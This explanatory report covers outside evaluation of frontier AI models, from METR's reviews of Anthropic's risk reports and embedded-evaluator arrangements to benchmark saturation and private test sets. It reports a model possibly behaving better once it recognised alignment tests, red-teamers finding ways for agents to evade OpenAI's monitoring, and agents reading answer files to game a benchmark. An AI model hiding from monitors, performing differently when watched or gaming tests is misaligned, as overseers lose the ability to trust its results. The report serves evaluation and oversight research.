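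METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, along with past trends and a little information from Anthropic. The judgment is reasonable for this model, but the next one may not have the same weaknesses.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which may be one reason they gave the safeguards little credit. Readers could not have learned this from the public report alone. They can find the reviewers' conclusion in METR's review, but they can't inspect the examples to judge whether it is fair.

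An earlier review could draw on the model's public use, an advantage this one partly lacked. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 has no such record, and Anthropic has no plans to release it. METR also worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests.

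These reviews can lead a company to change its case. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. METR thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### More access, less published evidence

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it. The first results concerned a different risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive private data as well as the internal report. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already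 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check only part of this work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Another expert might have reached a different interpretation, but outsiders can't examine the evidence.

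Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Cotra thinks this matters more than it would in an established field like financial auditing, where auditors can check accounts against agreed rules, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Publishing the evidence would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

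### A government test with unpublished tasks

Government testers can write tasks and keep them private, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. In September 2025 CAISI, the US centre that searched its test logs for cheating, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

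DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could test them without showing DeepSeek any questions. But this also meant DeepSeek couldn't check the private tasks for faults. CAISI was not neutral either. It belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation portrayed the models as a security threat without finding any malicious code in them. His objection concerns the security findings more than the capability scores. Outsiders can check part of those scores by repeating the public benchmarks, but they have to trust CAISI's results on the private tasks.

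CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also tried testing whole applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for tasks such as planning meals. NIST combined ordinary tests with deliberate attacks and user trials. This approach is closer to real use than a benchmark is, but it covers only applications that their makers volunteer.

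### AVERI's audits and what the law requires

AVERI, which took part in the Gemini pilot, wants to make deep access routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published when AVERI launched, defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims. Auditors would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. They would need secure access to private information, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

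The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Fortune (2026) likens Level 1 to the limited-access outside tests that companies already arrange. Audits at the bottom of the scale examine a system for a fixed period. Level 4 audits would check continuously and be designed to hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Without such labels, readers might give the same weight to METR's reading of a single report in October and its much deeper investigation in November.

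The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require an outsider to do it. The European Commission may also evaluate such models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to also have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

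The Act also requires "conformity assessments" for high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or social benefits. The makers of most such systems can do the assessment themselves, although Fortune describes it as external. Each assessment covers a particular use, so it wouldn't establish what a general-purpose model can do.

American rules require less. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, makes large developers disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

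### Who chooses the reviewers

Under these voluntary arrangements, a company can choose its reviewers and end their access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared office that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the job.

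The point about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about closeness is weaker, because a month after Gyges's essay, METR publicly called Anthropic's report "far from adequate". But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating, so the criticism doesn't show what either organisation would do if METR found the risk unacceptable.

Money can also compromise a reviewer. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. AVERI goes further and refuses cash from leading AI companies.

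OpenAI's arrangements are more mixed. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down. Mowshowitz treats this as relevant to judging Goodfire's motives.

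### Who approves the findings

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The terms of the November reviews were better in one way, because METR could disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had stronger protection, because none of the companies it covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had the right to approve it.

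Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls in between. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Another rule, which may matter more, prevents Apollo from publishing what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer privately mentioned that a monitor had been off for a month, and no record showed it, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

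### Time, staff and computing power

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months of work. Two researchers spent three weeks, about a sixteenth as much work, on an earlier test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they still found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a major stage of training.

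Finding a serious flaw or dangerous capability can take much less work than showing that a model has none. One success shows that a model can do something, but a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. A reviewer with little time or money is therefore more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it, and a company that wants a reassuring result benefits from that error.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if reviewers lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

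### Why companies hold information back

Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious users, and that details of its training and computing power are commercially sensitive. It gave a commercial reason for the November redactions, saying they were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it.

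The worry about security is reasonable, because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

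The limits can still be tighter than a company promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the November agreements, evaluators see what they and OpenAI agree each assessment needs, which Mowshowitz considers a retreat from the pledge. Reviewers limited in this way can test the claims they came to check, but they are less likely to find problems nobody thought to ask about.

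GovAI argues that embedding reviewers inside a company allows deeper access under stronger security controls. This helps prevent theft but doesn't help with commercial secrets, because the details that best show what a company's models can do may also be the ones its competitors most want.

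## Secrecy, age and size across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 benchmarks and concluded that secrecy doesn't keep a test useful for longer, though many benchmark makers keep their items private partly for that reason. Private tests seemed to saturate about as much as public ones.

To choose the benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks in these reports and kept the text-only ones that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. The final list includes MMLU, GSM8K, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, including its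 age, its size, who wrote the items and whether the test data was public.

By their measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those very highly.

### An index that shrinks the test

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and their scores are close to the highest achievable. They measure this with an index based on the scores of the first and fifth models, s₁ and s₅:

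R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the five models have identical scores, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. A benchmark counts as highly saturated from an index of 0.7 and very highly saturated from 0.9.

The index captures only the first half of the definition, because it treats the best score so far as the highest achievable. Five models that all scored 10% would get an index of 1, although most of the questions would still be unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but its top scores are only about 79%.

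The most important choice is in the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root, to stop the size of the test from dominating the result. Suppose the first model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on 2,500 items. The formula treats the test as if it had only 50 items:

SE = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14)/50) ≈ 0.065.

R is then 0.04/0.065, or about 0.62, which gives an index of about 0.68, just below the line for high saturation. With all 2,500 items, the standard error is about 0.009, so R is about 4.4 and the index is almost zero. The same scores can therefore make a benchmark look nearly highly saturated or easily able to separate its top models, depending on how many items are used to calculate the standard error.

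Some reduction in the effective number of items is reasonable where items form clusters, but taking the square root reduces it a great deal. With 2,500 items, this makes the standard error seven times as large, whereas the clusters in DROP only tripled it. As a result, any benchmark with more than about 116 items can count as highly saturated even when the difference between its first and fifth models is significant under the ordinary formula.

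Using the full number of items can only lower the index. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) would stay in the same one of the five saturation categories, so the other 49 would move to a less saturated one. The count of 29 would probably fall substantially. The table applies the formula to five benchmarks they use as examples, counting all items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with all items |
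|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | almost 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | almost 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | almost 0 |

The last column isn't clearly better. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the best model got 496 of 500 right and the fifth got 491. That gap could easily be chance, and almost nothing is left to solve, yet its index of 0.14 counts as "low" saturation. This is partly because the exponential falls so quickly that a gap just large enough to be significant gives an index of only 0.02.

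"Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate that depends heavily on the formula. It is also out of date, since the example scores come from 2025 models such as o3 and GPT-5.

### Larger tests and older tests

Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and they suggest making tests larger to keep them useful. Part of this finding follows from how the index is calculated, because it falls as a test gets larger even if the models' scores stay the same. If the first and fifth models score 90% and 86%, the index is 0.93 on a test with 100 items, 0.68 with 2,500 and 0.47 with 10,000.

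The advice is sound because a larger test can detect smaller differences. This follows from the formula for the standard error and doesn't depend on a study of 60 benchmarks. Whether top models take longer to converge on large tests is a separate question, which researchers could answer by comparing the raw gap in points between the first and fifth models on large and small tests of the same age.

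The evidence on age is less circular but weak. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference of about two benchmarks in a group of 20. The trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. They attribute the trend to years of developers tuning their models to the same target. Models have also had more time to improve on older tests.

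Age explains some other apparent advantages. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English ones, but they were newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49. Free-answer tests saturated about as much as multiple-choice tests. Questions written by experts seemed to hold up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though differences in age make this uncertain too.

### Four private benchmarks

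In the conference version of the study, 56 of the benchmarks are public and four are private. The February preprint lists 52 as public and eight as private, which suggests that deciding what counts as private is difficult.

Four benchmarks are too few to show that secrecy has no effect. Even if none of the four had been highly saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. If 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, four benchmarks picked at random would all fall outside that group about 6% of the time. Akhtar and colleagues compared the index itself, which carries more information than a yes-or-no classification, but with four values they could have detected only a very large effect.

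The selection method also tends to exclude well-protected tests. Most of the benchmarks qualified because several developers had reported scores on them. Developers usually run such tests themselves, which requires having the questions, so a test that outsiders run without sharing the questions would seldom appear in five company reports.

In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) nevertheless list private test sets under "Myth Busting". They say secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of questions a test contains. That is plausible, because developers can train on similar questions, but the comparison of four benchmarks with 56 can't confirm it. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that there is no evidence private tests saturate more slowly.

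The saturation index doesn't measure whether models earned their scores without having seen the answers, so even a much larger sample wouldn't show whether secrecy keeps scores honest. If models get better at mathematics, they will eventually solve a private mathematics test, and their scores will bunch together near 100%. FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated in this way, and leaked solutions can't explain it.

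Contamination can make a test look less saturated. If five equally able models have memorised different numbers of answers, their scores spread out and the saturation index falls. To learn whether secrecy stops memorisation from inflating scores, researchers have to compare the same models on questions they have seen and matched questions they haven't, as was done with GSM1k. A test stays hard only if its makers add harder or new questions, so hiding the existing ones isn't enough.

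### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, the answer key and the rules that turn answers into a score. The design covers the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that the test measures it.

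Truong and colleagues compare several tests of AI systems with the SAT, the American university admission test, which they take as their model. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so admissions officers can judge how much weight to give a score without seeing the questions.

| Test | Kept private | Made public | Main weakness |
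|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Current questions | Specifications and validity studies | Secrecy relies on people's limited memory |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Test images, often even after the test | Protocols, results and analyses of errors | Few details of the tasks |
| SEAL, from Scale AI | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale AI also supplies training data to developers |
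| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing | Questions, answers and scoring code | Developers can train on the questions |

NIST can run a company's face recognition algorithm without showing the company the test images, which is rarely possible with a closed language model. SEAL therefore excludes models whose developers may already have seen its prompts. A developer may keep the questions from its first test, so private-only benchmarks can still be contaminated, although a session description from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, calls this "impossible by design".

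At the other extreme, anyone can rerun the whole of HELM or look for mistakes in it, though its medical version withholds some items to protect patients' privacy. HELM covers 42 kinds of task and seven measures, including fairness and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Truong and colleagues are inconsistent about scoring. They define the rule for matching answers to the key as private content, but later include scoring methods in the design that should be public. Whether scoring is public matters because many of the errors in current benchmarks come from faulty graders. If the makers of PHYBench had kept its grading program secret, outsiders couldn't have discovered why a correct formula scored zero.

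### Why some unpredictability might deter gaming

The case for secrecy rests on incentives as well as the risk of memorised answers. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which one side sets a test and the other decides how to prepare. They compare a benchmark to a contract that rewards a worker for measured performance, where a worker who knows exactly what is measured will neglect everything else.

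Suppose a developer has ten weeks to prepare a model, and each week spent on coding or medicine raises the score in that subject by one point. If the benchmark's maintainer announces beforehand that coding makes up 80% of the total and medicine 20%, ten weeks of coding add 8 points and ten weeks of medicine add 2, so the developer will ignore medicine. Suppose instead that the maintainer tosses a coin after the model is finished to decide which subject gets the 80%. Ten weeks on one subject then add either 8 points or 2, an average of 5, while five weeks on each add 5 for certain, so a developer who dislikes risk will prepare for both.

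The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer showed that this kind of lottery can work better than any fully open scheme. Their result assumes that the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks the worker finds easy. The second assumption fits AI developers well, but the first is doubtful because a developer who can test many variants and publish only the best may welcome risk. A noisier score would make the best of 27 attempts, as on Chatbot Arena, look even better, so the lottery needs a rule that every result counts.

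A hidden but fixed set of questions is more predictable than a random selection, because developers can learn about it from repeated scores and pool what they learn. Truong and colleagues also cite a model in which secrecy backfires because the tester doesn't know what the other side believes about the test. None of these models has been fitted to the behaviour of AI companies, so they show that unpredictability could deter gaming but not how much it does.

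### The price of secrecy

The most practical objection to secret questions is that fewer people check them for errors. FrontierMath's maintainers took eighteen months to announce that a large share of its problems were faulty. Publishing the benchmark's design would hardly have helped, because someone has to read a problem to see that its answer is wrong. Maintainers could let outside experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, but each new reader makes a leak more likely.

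Outsiders also can't rerun a private test, so they can't check whether a model failed because of its own limits or because the tester chose a poor scaffold. Nor can they use the test years later to compare an old model with a new one. Publishing the questions after the tester retires them would solve part of this problem, but customers would already have relied on the scores.

Secrecy also gives maintainers more power. They decide which questions to drop, which models to test and when to admit a mistake, and a developer who suspects unfair grading may be unable to prove it. Truong and colleagues warn that a maintainer who sells other services could subtly shape a test to favour its clients. Scale AI could do this unintentionally if the same people write a customer's training data and SEAL's test questions. Publishing SEAL's design would show which abilities it is meant to test, but not whether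 its questions resemble the customer's data.

### Private tests in a leading index

Despite these objections, secrecy is becoming more common. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models using an index that combines nine tests. In the October 2026 version, private tests make up 60% of the weight.

| Private test | Weight | Public test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% |
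| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | HLE-Diamond | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | GDP.pdf | 5% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | | |

The private share was 40% in early September, already double that of the previous version. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the September increase was meant to prevent gaming. A larger private share does limit the effect of gaming. If a developer inflates its scores on every public test by 5 points, its index rises by 4 points when public tests carry 80% of the weight, but by only 2 when they carry 40%.

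"Private" covers several arrangements here. In September, Artificial Analysis counted CritPt as private because its solutions were hidden, but a developer can still work on the questions. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase itself, while FrontierCode comes from Cognition, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* links AutomationBench to the software company Zapier. Readers have to trust several organisations, some of which sell their own products.

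Even with the larger private share, Artificial Analysis will still have to replace tests as models improve and correct errors in answer keys. In the September update, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, because models had saturated it. It also corrected errors in the answer key of another test.

### What a saturated test can still measure

Researchers can keep using a saturated test instead of replacing it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, kept working with CORE-Bench Hard after leading agents had nearly reached its maximum score. In each task, an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper and has to get the code running and answer questions about the results.

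To find faults in the tasks, they first searched the strong agents' logs, with the help of AI models, for answers that were marked wrong but looked right, or were marked right but looked undeserved. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file containing the answer, which the agent could read without running any code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults.

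The corrected version, with repairs and ten new tasks, had 39 tasks in total. It was also saturated, as the best agent solved all 39 and several others solved 38. Agents did about as well on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, so the high scores didn't depend on the original fields.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The scaffold made an even larger difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but only 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 82.1% with a third scaffold, OpenCode. No scaffold was best for every model, so a ranking based on a single scaffold can still favour some models.

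Agents with equal scores also failed on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. It solved every task with at least one of the scaffolds tested, so choosing the right scaffold for each task would have given a perfect score.

Nadgir and colleagues then ran five agents five more times each and had them rate their confidence. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. Their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a scientist couldn't use them to decide which results to check.

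Like accuracy, these other measures are reliable only if the test items can't be answered by copying or memorisation. An agent that copies an answer from a file is cheap and consistent, and so is a model that has memorised it. If Nadgir and colleagues had compared costs before removing the shortcuts, they might have rewarded the agents that did the least work.

Finally, they measured whether an agent helps people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers, in 50 sessions of up to three hours. Who could use GPT-5.4 for which paper was decided at random. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit the time limit and none of the sessions with AI did.

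METR found the opposite in early 2025, when AI slowed experienced programmers by 19%. The results are compatible because GPT-5.4 is a much newer model and these researchers were working with unfamiliar code, where help is more useful. But Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers for the 20 papers, so they measured how much faster people finished, not whether they got the right result. All five participants also co-wrote the study and knew which sessions used AI.
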